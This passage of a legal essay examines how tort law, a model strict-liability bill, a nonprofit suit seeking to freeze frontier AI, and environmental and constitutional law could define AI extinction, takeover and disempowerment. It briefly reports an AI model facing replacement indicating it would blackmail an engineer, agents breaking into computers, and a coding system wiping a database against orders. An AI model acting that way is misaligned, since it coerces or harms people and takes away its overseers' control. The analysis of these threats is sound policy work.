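In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. He argues that liability addresses the core problem directly because it makes developers pay for risks they impose on others. This is a strong argument for accidents that a company can pay for, but the case for relying mainly on liability is weak for extinction because it depends on smaller accidents happening first as warnings, much larger insurance coverage and a change in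 constitutional law.

### A model bill for strict liability

In July 2026, an advocacy group published a simpler proposal, Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Under this model bill, developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- serious injury to 500 or more;
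- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

The harm can come from one event or build up over any 12-month period. Ten attacks that each killed 20 people would count if they all happened within a year, but not if they happened a year apart.

Victims would not have to prove that a model was defective, and a developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted on its own. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. Victims could bring class actions, and a state attorney general could seek civil penalties. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for five years if later versions or uses of the model caused reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm.

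The bill treats frontier development as ultra-hazardous only when a model causes catastrophic harm. A company that took a 1 percent risk of extinction but caused no harm would therefore owe nothing under the bill. The bill adds to existing law, so people could still bring other claims, but those normally require an injury too.

The recoverable disaster would qualify because it damages hospitals and the grid, although its 60 deaths fall short of the 100-death threshold. It wouldn't matter how closely the attackers had supervised the AI system, which is an advantage over California's definition. The extinction pandemic would meet the threshold within days, but the right to sue is useful only while there are living victims and working courts. A bloodless takeover might count as a disruption of infrastructure, unless the AI system kept everything running. The milder form of gradual disempowerment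 would not count, even though harm is added up over a year, because each year's total would be zero.

### Asking a court to stop development

A court can also issue an injunction, which orders a company to stop doing something, before any harm occurs. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, requested one in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12, 2026, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business.

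California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private plaintiff can get an injunction under it but not damages, so the nonprofits do not have to put a price on extinction. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves;
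- building AI that is about as intelligent as humans in most fields, or more so;
- deploying powerful AI that creates a risk of catastrophe;
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers;
- deploying AI that its developers may be unable to contain.

The nonprofits also call this conduct a public nuisance, a long-established legal term for something that harms the health or property of a whole community. They want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had when they filed, EconoTimes reported. They also want it to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

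That order would cover more existential scenarios than most statutory definitions, because it is a capability trigger. But it would let companies keep selling their existing models, so firms and ministries could go on handing decisions to those models. A judge would also need a way to decide whether a new model that is better at chemistry and worse at law is "more capable".

The companies could argue that California has already chosen how to regulate this danger, since SB 53 lets them develop frontier models as long as they publish and follow safety frameworks. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that the unfair competition law cannot prohibit what another law clearly permits, but also that a legislature does not permit something merely by failing to prohibit it. SB 53 requires disclosure about certain risks but does not declare the development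 of superintelligence lawful, so the nonprofits could reasonably reply that *Cel-Tech* does not bar their claim.

#### What the companies' leaders said

The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They allege that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, up to the death of everyone on Earth. The nonprofits' evidence for this varies in quality.

In 2015, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Tamlyn Hunt, who had earlier sued OpenAI over similar dangers, quoted a looser version in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* and thought Altman was probably joking. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has spoken of "civilization destruction". Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, though that need not mean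 extinction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta mentioned only "many important concerns", including whether humanity keeps control of superintelligence. A Google DeepMind paper comes closest to describing existential catastrophe when it refers to harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

The most useful statement in court may come from the filing for Anthropic's share sale, where the company wrote that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. Companies tend to list every conceivable danger in such filings, but they can be held liable for misleading investors in them. If insurers cannot cover the harm, damages awarded later cannot repair it either, which is what the nonprofits need to show to get an injunction.

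#### Standing: the loss of a little money

Standing is the right to bring a particular case. To have standing under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They have a fair chance under California law. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organization can have standing if it spends staff time responding to a practice that threatens its mission, though spending on the lawsuit itself does not count.

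The nonprofits may therefore have standing under this law because of a few salaries, but not because eight billion people might die. Federal courts have been less receptive. Hunt asked one to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted certain safety measures, and alleged an "imminent and potentially irreversible" risk, as MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* reported. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). It relied on precedents that require a personal stake, under which neither broad concerns nor expertise is enough. Hunt filed an amended complaint, and in October 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

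American courts usually look for a plaintiff with a particular loss, so a danger that threatens everyone equally is the hardest for any single person to sue over. Some constitutional and environmental courts, however, have been willing to protect future generations.

#### Is the harm too speculative?

The nonprofits' factual case covers events that have already happened: the Hugging Face breach, unauthorized access to an Australian health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also covers extinction and permanent loss of control, which have not happened.

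Courts can stop a nuisance before it hurts anyone. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the closure of a chemical waste site because experts had convinced the trial judge that leaks or explosions were highly probable. Those experts could study the soil and the chemicals, but nobody has comparable evidence about a superintelligent system that does not yet exist. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts that anyone can sue over existential risk before disaster strikes.

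Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems substantial but the requested order much harder to justify. He objects that the nonprofits tend to treat incomplete understanding as inability to control, although people manage aircraft and medicines they cannot predict perfectly. His objection is weaker because companies have recently lost control of their agents several times. But an injunction has to fit the harm the plaintiffs prove. Proof that agents break into computers supports an order to contain such agents better, or not to run them at all, but does not by itself support a freeze on every more capable model.

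#### The irreparable-injury test

Courts normally grant an injunction only against irreparable injury, which is harm that money cannot adequately repair. Extinction is the clearest case of such harm. But in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a plaintiff seeking an injunction before trial must show that irreparable injury is likely, not merely possible. California judges weigh both the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other.

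The federal judge Richard Posner wrote a similar balance as a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A court should grant the order before trial if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

where *P* is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, *H₁* the irreparable harm if the court refuses the order, and *H₂* the irreparable harm to the defendant if it grants one. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the nonprofits have a 10 percent chance of winning and that a freeze would cost the companies $100 billion. The freeze is justified if it prevents more than $900 billion of expected harm. At $80 quadrillion for extinction, it would have to reduce the probability of extinction by about one in 89,000.

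Many AI researchers would consider that a low bar, but no witness could prove that the freeze clears it, because the freeze would bind only five companies and competitors abroad would carry on. A judge who accepted the calculation would also have to accept it from the next plaintiff with a frightening theory and no evidence. Requiring that the harm be likely excludes such cases, but it also excludes a case based on a 5 percent chance of extinction, which hardly anyone would call negligible.

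The same court acted quickly in April 2026, when the danger was to one identified person. In Doe's *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), an anonymous woman asked it to keep her former boyfriend, a ChatGPT user, off OpenAI's products, claiming he put her in immediate danger. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The woman could identify the threat and its source, and OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order changed almost nothing for the company.

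### Responses so far

Bot Mutiny reported that, as of November 13, no defendant had filed a response to the nonprofits' complaint and no court had ruled on it. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately reply to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Anthropic's draft federal bill would bar state courts from granting the kind of order the nonprofits seek.

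State governments may be able to sue more easily, because they act on behalf of the public and usually don't need to show that they lost money themselves. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. After the filing, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states sued the company in October. Claims Journal reported that they want penalties and an order against self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. Their complaints center on users whom ChatGPT allegedly coached to harm themselves or others, so these cases have identifiable victims.

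Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described an antitrust suit filed in September, which alleges that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and potentially harmed paying subscribers. Whatever the suit's merits, courts know how to measure the injury to a subscriber who paid for a worse product.

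## Environmental and constitutional law: irreversible harm and future generations

Environmental lawyers had trouble finding plaintiffs long before AI, because animals have no financial losses to claim and people not yet born cannot sue. Laws on wildlife, pollution and the climate address this problem partly by protecting things that the AI statutes leave out, such as the survival of a species, the chance to undo a decision, and the freedom people will have decades from now.

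### "In danger of extinction"

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 defines an endangered species as one "in danger of extinction throughout all or a significant portion of its range", according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 3. Definitions*. The definition excludes only insect pests whose protection would pose an "overwhelming and overriding risk to man". A threatened species is one likely to become endangered "within the foreseeable future".

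Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the Endangered Species Act doesn't require a casualty count, dollar figure, single incident or listed kind of conduct. A bird species that loses a little habitat every year for forty years can qualify as endangered, even if each landowner acted lawfully. Officials can also step in before a species is endangered by listing it as "threatened". The Act doesn't specify how probable extinction must be for a species to be in "danger", but it requires the government to base its decision on the best available science, without considering economic costs.

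The Endangered Species Act defines wildlife as "any member of the animal kingdom", which on a literal reading includes people. A judge is unlikely to treat humans as an endangered species, but the Act shows that Congress can write a workable rule about extinction, at least for other species.

### The dam and the snail darter

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1973 the zoologist David Etnier discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the river, and about four months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. The fish numbered perhaps 10,000 to 15,000. The Secretary of the Interior determined that it apparently lived only in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood.

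Local citizens and others sued to stop the dam. The trial judge agreed that it would probably put the fish's survival at risk, but refused to intervene, partly because the spending was irreversible. The project was about 80 percent complete, $53 million would be lost, and Congress had made an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources".

An appeals court disagreed, and in *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold its order against the dam. Earlier wildlife laws had required federal agencies to protect species only "insofar as is practicable", but Congress dropped that phrase in 1973. Chief Justice Warren Burger concluded that Congress meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". He wrote that Congress had treated the value of a species as "incalculable", and that judges had no authority to make "fine utilitarian calculations" weighing it against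 $100 million.

In *TVA v. Hill*, the Court did not have to put a dollar value on the snail darter, because Congress had already done the weighing that Posner's formula leaves to a judge. A similar statute on human extinction would spare plaintiffs from arguing over whether eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion.

They would still have to argue over whether extinction is likely, and in a case about AI that argument would take up most of the trial. By the time TVA v. Hill reached the Supreme Court, the TVA no longer seriously disputed that the dam would wipe out the known snail darters or destroy their habitat, and nobody had asked a court to review the Secretary's findings.

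The prediction about the fish was also wrong. Snail darters survived in other rivers, and the government took them off the endangered species list in 2022. After biologists had been able to catch and count the fish for fifty years, *Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon* (2025) concluded that the snail darter had never been a separate species, but was a population of the stargazing darter, described in 1886. Legal Planet's *What Is a Species* (2025) points out that the legal result might have been the same, because the Act also protects subspecies and distinct populations.

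#### How long "whatever the cost" lasted

In 1978 Congress created a committee of senior officials that could exempt projects from the Act. The committee unanimously refused to exempt the dam, so Congress exempted it in 1979 through a rider on a spending bill, and work resumed, as Yale Scientific's *Little Fish Big Dam* (2025) recounts.

On March 31, 2026, the Endangered Species Committee exempted oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, the third exemption in its history, Greene (2026) reported. The meeting lasted about 15 minutes, according to The Lens' *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico*, although the administration had noted that the drilling was "likely to jeopardize the continued existence of the Rice's whale". The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026)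 lists among the legal grounds a subsection that requires the committee to grant any exemption the Secretary of Defense finds necessary for national security. If an AI law had the same exception, a defense secretary who believed the country was in a race with a rival could exempt developers from it, and developers have the most reason to skip precautions during a race.

### Acting without full certainty

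Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, when there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, a state may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.

Because of the word "or", damage can qualify by being either serious or irreversible. If the principle applied to AI, the recoverable disaster would count as serious, and a takeover in which nobody dies would count as irreversible. Unlike Anthropic's draft bill, the principle doesn't require the damage to be imminent, and RAND's finding that AI risk is "deeply uncertain" would not justify delay.

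However, the precautionary principle only stops governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay. It doesn't set how much evidence is enough, and a government can still decline to act by arguing that a measure would cost too much. It also doesn't help when both choices carry a risk of irreversible harm. If a government delays an AI system that would have found a cure, and patients die in the meantime, their deaths are irreversible too.

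### Declaring what cannot be undone

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires US agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before taking a major action that significantly affects the environment. The statement must disclose any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of federal resources.

The National Environmental Policy Act had already delayed the Tellico Dam before anyone sued over the snail darter. A judge stopped construction for about 21 months, until the Tennessee Valley Authority published an adequate environmental impact statement. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley* (1989), the Supreme Court confirmed that the act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so it allows an agency to cause irreversible harm if the agency first discloses that harm.

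SB 53 also relies mainly on disclosure, but it does not require developers to say which of their steps are irreversible. Some of these steps are easy to identify, such as publishing a model's weights. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published.

#### The collider cases

Some plaintiffs have used environmental law to try to prevent human extinction. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, studied the disputes over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that critics feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. In *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2008), opponents sued in the federal court in Hawaii that later dismissed Hunt's case against OpenAI. They argued that the United States, which had helped pay for the collider, should have published an environmental impact statement.

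These plaintiffs also lost. The judge ruled that the American share of the project was too small to count as a major federal action. In 2010, the appeals court found their fear too speculative to give them standing, and added that the lack of an impact statement would not cause the Earth's destruction.

Arvidsson explains that judges struggle with such claims because only a small community of physicists understands the science. A judge therefore has to rely on the people whose experiment is in dispute. If nobody can quantify the risk, the judge may have little choice but to dismiss the claim as speculative.

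Arvidsson would have a reviewer examine how reliable the safety assessment is, instead of how likely disaster is. The reviewer would ask who did the assessment, whether bias or carelessness affected it, and whether it rested on flawed information or incomplete understanding. These questions suit the AI industry, where companies largely assess their own models, and a court can answer them without deciding how likely extinction is. But Arvidsson designed the approach mainly for sudden accidents that would kill everyone, and there may be no safety assessment to review in cases of gradual disempowerment.

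### Two senses of "irreversible"

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), distinguished two senses of "irreversible." A decision can be irreversible because it gives up flexibility that people may later want. Economists call the value of that flexibility "option value." A loss can also be irreversible because it destroys something irreplaceable, so that no amount of money makes up for it. Sunstein thought that option value best fits climate change and that irreplaceability fits the extinction of species.

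Option value and irreplaceability both appear in the history of the Endangered Species Act. A House committee report that Burger quoted argued from option value, calling species "potential resources" that might "provide answers to questions which we have not yet learned to ask". Its example was a chemical that regulates human ovulation. Researchers found the chemical in a common plant and would never have tried to make it if the plant had died out first. Burger treated a species as irreplaceable when he refused to weigh its "incalculable" value against the cost of a dam.

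#### What waiting is worth

Suppose that a government can dam a valley now for a benefit of 10. If it waits a few years, scientists have a 30 percent chance of discovering something in the valley that is worth 30 and that the dam would have destroyed. If they find nothing, the government builds the dam later, for a benefit of 8. The expected value of waiting is

0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 8 = 14.6

Ruling out the dam for good is worth 0.3 × 30, or 9. An official who considered only building now or never building would therefore build now and get 10. The freedom to decide later is worth another 4.6. With these payoffs, waiting is better than building now whenever the chance of a discovery is above one in eleven.

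Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. If the government still didn't know what was in the valley when it had to decide, its best choice would be to leave the valley alone, which is worth 9, less than it would have gained by building at once. Similarly, a pause in AI development has option value if researchers use it to find out whether a system is safe, but much less if the system can hide what they are looking for.

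Delay can also make a project less valuable. If a dam built late were worth 1 instead of 8, waiting would be worth 9.7, slightly less than building now. A company makes this kind of argument when it says it expects a foreign rival to overtake it during a pause.

Option value suits permanent disempowerment better than extinction. People who can still change course can correct their mistakes, including mistakes about what they want, so a legislature can value that ability without deciding which future is best. This partly answers Cremer and Kemp's complaint that nobody can protect an undefined potential. But somebody still has to supply the 30 and the 0.3, and nobody has evidence for either figure in the case of AI.

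Extinction removes the people who would choose as well as their choices, so treating humanity as irreplaceable seems more natural. But that approach gives no guidance on small probabilities. If nothing can compensate for extinction, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it appears to outweigh any benefit, and a prosecutor could find that much risk in almost any research program. "Whatever the cost" worked as a rule for the snail darter because everyone in court accepted that the dam would probably destroy the species.

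### Germany's emissions budget and the freedom of later years

A German climate law of 2019 required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, but left later targets to the government. Teenagers, residents of the North Sea coast and islands, and people in Bangladesh and Nepal were among those who complained that the law did too little. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) held that part of the law was unconstitutional. Its reasoning comes closer to the idea of lost potential than anything in the AI statutes.

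Germany's constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for future generations. The legislature adopted the international goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. Because warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, a temperature limit implies a limit on total emissions, called a carbon budget. A government advisory council put Germany's share of that budget from 2020 onward at 6.7 gigatonnes, based on its population and a 67 percent chance of staying within 1.75°C.

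The law allowed about 7 gigatonnes of all greenhouse gases by 2030, and carbon dioxide makes up about 88 percent of German emissions:

7 × 0.88 ≈ 6.2 gigatonnes

That would leave about half a gigatonne for the years after 2030, an amount the judges thought would barely last another year. Nearly everything people do, from driving to heating a home, still causes emissions. Once the budget ran out, the constitution would require severe limits on such activities. The judges therefore treated the emissions that the law currently permitted as an interference with people's future freedom. They held that one generation may not use up most of the budget and leave the next to practice "radical abstinence".

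This reasoning avoids the problem of the missing plaintiff because the teenagers were defending their own freedom in the 2030s and beyond, so they did not have to speak for the unborn. They could bring the claim even though millions of others were in the same position. Verfassungsblog's *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023) describes the result as a right to have opportunities for freedom distributed proportionately over time.

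The judges also held that a state may not escape its duty by pointing to other countries' emissions, even though Germany produces about 2 percent of the world's carbon dioxide and cannot stop climate change alone. They added that countries have to act partly so that others will trust them and act too. On the same reasoning, an AI company could not defend its part in gradual disempowerment by saying that its competitors would carry on without it.

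The remedy was modest because the budget was so uncertain. The world's remaining budget for the 1.5°C goal was about 420 gigatonnes from 2018, but that estimate could be off by 400 gigatonnes in either direction because of uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds. The judges therefore found that the legislature had failed to guard against the risk, but not that Germany's law exceeded the country's budget. They gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to plan for the years after 2030. Within months, it raised the cut for 2030 to 65 percent and set a target of 88 percent for 2040.

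### The International Court of Justice on an "existential problem"

On July 23, 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of the UN General Assembly. The judges call climate change an "urgent and existential threat" and "an existential problem of planetary proportions". They do not define "existential", and no duty depends on the word. States must use due diligence to prevent "significant harm" to the climate, a far lower threshold than existential harm. Some countries had used the word literally to refer to their own existence as states, which rising seas endanger.

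The judges wrote that people alive today are trustees for future generations and must pass on decent living conditions. But they treated this idea, like Principle 15, as a guide to interpreting other rules, so it creates no new duties and gives future people no claim of their own.

The opinion's rules on who may bring a claim are more novel. States owe the duty to protect the climate to all other states, so even a country that has not been harmed can demand that another stop violating it, though it cannot claim compensation for itself. American law, by contrast, usually requires plaintiffs to show that they were injured.

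An advisory opinion is not binding. The judges noted that, once the damage is done, restoring the earlier situation may be "difficult or unfeasible", and that compensation requires proof of a sufficiently direct causal link. They concluded that international law has an "important but ultimately limited role".

### What would count as a baseline for human control?

None of these rules governs AI takeovers, but a legislature could borrow their ideas.

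| Scenario | Danger of extinction (Endangered Species Act) | Serious or irreversible damage (Principle 15) | Loss of future freedom (German order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recoverable disaster | No | Yes, as serious | No |
| 2. Extinction pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the right to life fits better |
| 3. Bloodless takeover | No, unless extinction would follow | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Gradual disempowerment | No, unless extinction would follow | Yes, if people could identify it in time | Yes, if people could measure the loss |
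| 5. Permanent rule by a few | No, unless extinction would follow | Yes | Yes, while the courts remain independent |

The German idea covers every scenario in which people survive but permanently lose control. It worked in Germany, however, because the judges were dealing with emissions, which can be measured in tonnes. The International Court of Justice could also rely on a scientific panel whose reports every participant accepted as the best available science. Those reports compare today's greenhouse gas concentrations with those of at least the past 800,000 years.

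The comparison with wildlife has limits even for human extinction, where counting people is easy. Biologists can often see that a species is in danger because its numbers are falling or its habitat is shrinking, but the human population could be at a record high just before an AI-designed pandemic.

Control over the future is much harder to measure. The share of output that workers receive, which Kulveit and colleagues cite and statisticians already track, is an unreliable measure because it could fall from 60 percent to 40 in a country whose citizens tax AI companies and vote freely, or stay at 60 percent under a dictatorship. The share of official decisions that a person approves is easy to count but also easy to fake, since a clerk who signs 500 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute to review each one.

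A better measure would be whether people can take decision-making back from AI systems. A ministry could run for a week without its AI systems and record which tasks its staff still managed. If they completed 90 of 100 tasks in 2027 and 60 in 2032, the decline would be visible while there was time to respond. This resembles the British bill's test of whether officials can still carry out their functions. The choice of tasks would matter a great deal, because a tax office that cannot process returns by hand has not lost control of tax policy as long as people can still change the system's instructions or replace it.

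A baseline also needs a starting point. Climate scientists compare temperatures with the period from 1850 to 1900, before most industrial emissions. Human control has no comparable period, because it has always been partial and very unequal. In 1900, most of the world's adults could not vote. A law that used 2025 as its baseline would protect that year's distribution of power, including the power of dictators whose subjects already had little control.

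These choices need not stop a legislature. Governments also chose the temperature goal politically, and the German judges accepted it and held the legislature to it. A parliament could decide which powers people must always be able to take back. But the judges could convert the temperature goal into an emissions budget because physicists understand roughly how emissions cause warming. Nobody knows how many failed tasks in a ministry would mean that a society can no longer recover control. Even with the physics, the judges thought the budget too uncertain to enforce as an exact limit, and ordered the legislature to make a plan.

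## What the definitions share, and how they could reach extinction and disempowerment

No AI law has an equivalent of Germany's emissions budget. The table compares how the AI laws, the US risk act of 2022 and the main bills treat the five scenarios. "Arguable" means the result depends on the facts or on how a court reads the words.

| Text and term | Legal force | Recoverable disaster | Extinction pandemic | Bloodless takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Permanent rule by a few |
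|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, "catastrophic risk" | Binds companies (New York from January 2027) | Arguable | Covered | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Binds companies | Covered | Covered | Covered | Arguable | Arguable |
| US act of 2022, "existential risk" | Binds government only | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
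| US act of 2022, "global catastrophic risk" | Binds government only | Not covered | Covered | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Anthropic's draft, blocking power | Not law | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
| S. 2938, "adverse AI incident" | Not law | Covered | Arguable | Covered | Covered | Arguable |
| Sanders-Casar bill, banned systems | Not law | Covered | Covered | Covered | Arguable | Covered |
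| Sobel's UK bill, banned systems | Not law | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Arguable | Arguable |

The texts that bind companies today define danger by the harm it does. California's definition is based on casualties and dollar losses, the EU's is based on damage to health, safety, rights or society, and neither mentions extinction. The texts that do mention extinction or disempowerment either bind only the government, like the 2022 act, or are not law, like S. 2938 and the Sanders-Casar bill. California's definition clearly covers one of the five scenarios, while the Sanders-Casar bill, which has little chance of passing, covers four.

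The EU entry in the table shows that a binding law can cover a bloodless takeover. Only S. 2938 clearly covers gradual disempowerment, and the consequence under that bill would be a report to Congress.

### Why legislators left extinction out

Legislators prefer to address provable harms, and there is good evidence that this preference shaped SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) distinguishes harms that have already happened, such as deepfakes and lost jobs, from "less-established" ones, including the loss of human control over AI. It borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report to describe the problem that legislators who act early may adopt useless measures, while those who wait for stronger evidence may act too late. Amendments made the same month also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to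 those that had caused harm.

Still, the law covers biological weapons made with AI. Nobody had yet killed 50 people with one, but the committee could cite experiments. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students with chatbots took an hour to identify four potential pandemic pathogens. Researchers who altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity got 40,000 potential chemical weapons from it in six hours. The committee also cited a test in which a model facing replacement indicated that it would blackmail the engineer responsible. SB 53 covers models that evade control, too. Such experiments can reveal a dangerous ability, but they can't show that extinction or a permanent takeover would follow. The need for proof therefore explains fairly well why the definition combines dangerous conduct with harm of a familiar size.

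There is also good evidence that sponsors worried about ridicule. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener complained that certain opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" who believed in science fiction. He then discussed pathogens and power cuts. The RAISE Act's sponsors similarly cited a warning that society might lose control over general-purpose AI, but described their bill as a response to severe risks such as bioweapons and automated crime, in material that the New York State Senate published while the bill awaited the governor's signature.

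This evidence is indirect, because no sponsor has said they left out extinction for fear that their bill would fail. SB 1047 avoided the subject and was still vetoed. The Sanders-Casar bill doesn't show that naming disempowerment keeps a bill from passing, since Cappelletti reports that Congress has struggled to agree on much less sweeping AI rules. The bill's supporters include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Legislators may find it easier to raise the subject when people who build AI raise it too.

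The argument that a low threshold already covers the worst case has some support. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer for one of SB 1047's sponsors, told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that people did not need to find a killer-robot scenario plausible to support the bill, because AI could also cause "relatively banal" catastrophes. Calvin was explaining why skeptics should support the bill, not how its sponsors had chosen the wording, but his reasoning is consistent with the argument. The argument explains why the definitions omit extinction, but not why they omit a takeover in which nobody dies.

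The other two explanations are conjecture. Penalties are useless after extinction, which is a good reason to leave extinction out of a law on damages. But SB 53 punishes failures such as not publishing a document, and the attorney general can act on those before any catastrophe. Wiener's letter does not mention the problem.

People disagree about permanence and humanity's potential, but they hardly disagree about whether extinction is bad. Even so, legislators often write contested values into law. The EU protects "fundamental rights", and S. 2938 refers to "healthy labor markets". Disagreement about values might explain why no enacted AI law mentions disempowerment, but nobody involved in SB 1047 or SB 53 is on record as saying so.

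### A higher tier, or a longer count

The smallest change to California's definition would be to add a second, higher threshold with stronger duties. SB 53 currently imposes few duties that could be strengthened. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, published in November 2025, the advocacy group ARI pointed out that the law would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovered in a model already on the market. The company must follow its own safety framework, but it can replace that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

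A legislature could keep California's figure of 50 casualties as the threshold for disclosure and set a higher threshold for requiring companies to withhold a model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophic harm. Five million deaths would be 100,000 times California's figure.

A higher tier would not cover any more of the five scenarios, because California already covers the extinction pandemic, but it would require companies to do more about that scenario. Developers could apply the tier in advance if it depended on the type of weapon. Smallpox spreads from person to person, while anthrax rarely does, so help with smallpox belongs in the higher tier. The rule would mistakenly restrict some vaccine research, because people who make vaccines against contagious diseases ask many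 of the same questions as people who want to spread those diseases.

It would be a mistake to define the tier by a maximum probability. If the law tolerates a 1 percent chance of 60 deaths, it tolerates 0.6 expected deaths. The equivalent for extinction is

0.6 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 13 billion

No test could show that a model is that safe. The higher tier would have to require particular precautions instead.

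Another option is to add up harm across incidents, as the original RAISE Act allowed. The effect depends on whether the law keeps California's list of conduct, which covers weapons, autonomous crime and evasion of control. If it does, AI agents that stole $2,000 from each of a million people would pass the $1 billion threshold, which seems right. But the definition would still exclude gradual disempowerment, which involves none of the listed conduct.

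Without the list, the definition could cover the harsher form of gradual disempowerment, in which people die over many years because they cannot get food or land. It would also cover a chatbot with a billion users whose bad medical advice killed one user in ten million. Those 100 deaths would reflect a serious product defect, but they would not threaten humanity. Developers would have to predict how often a model will cause harm as well as how much. The definition would still miss the milder form of gradual disempowerment, and any takeover in which nobody dies or loses property, because there would be no deaths or losses to add up.

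### Grading loss of control by severity and persistence

A definition could instead treat permanence as part of severity, as the EU's Code of Practice does when it lists irreversibility among its contributing characteristics. A workable rule has to combine how long a harm lasts with how bad it is. Permanence alone would cover far too much, including things nobody calls a catastrophe, such as the keyboard layout of 1870s typewriters, which has outlasted every attempt to replace it.

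Stix and colleagues, of the research organization Apollo Research, proposed such a combination for loss of control in 2025. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to stop the AI system from causing more harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. They distinguish three grades:

- **Deviation:** the event causes limited harm and people can easily contain it. In one real case, a coding system wiped a company's database after users had told it to change nothing.
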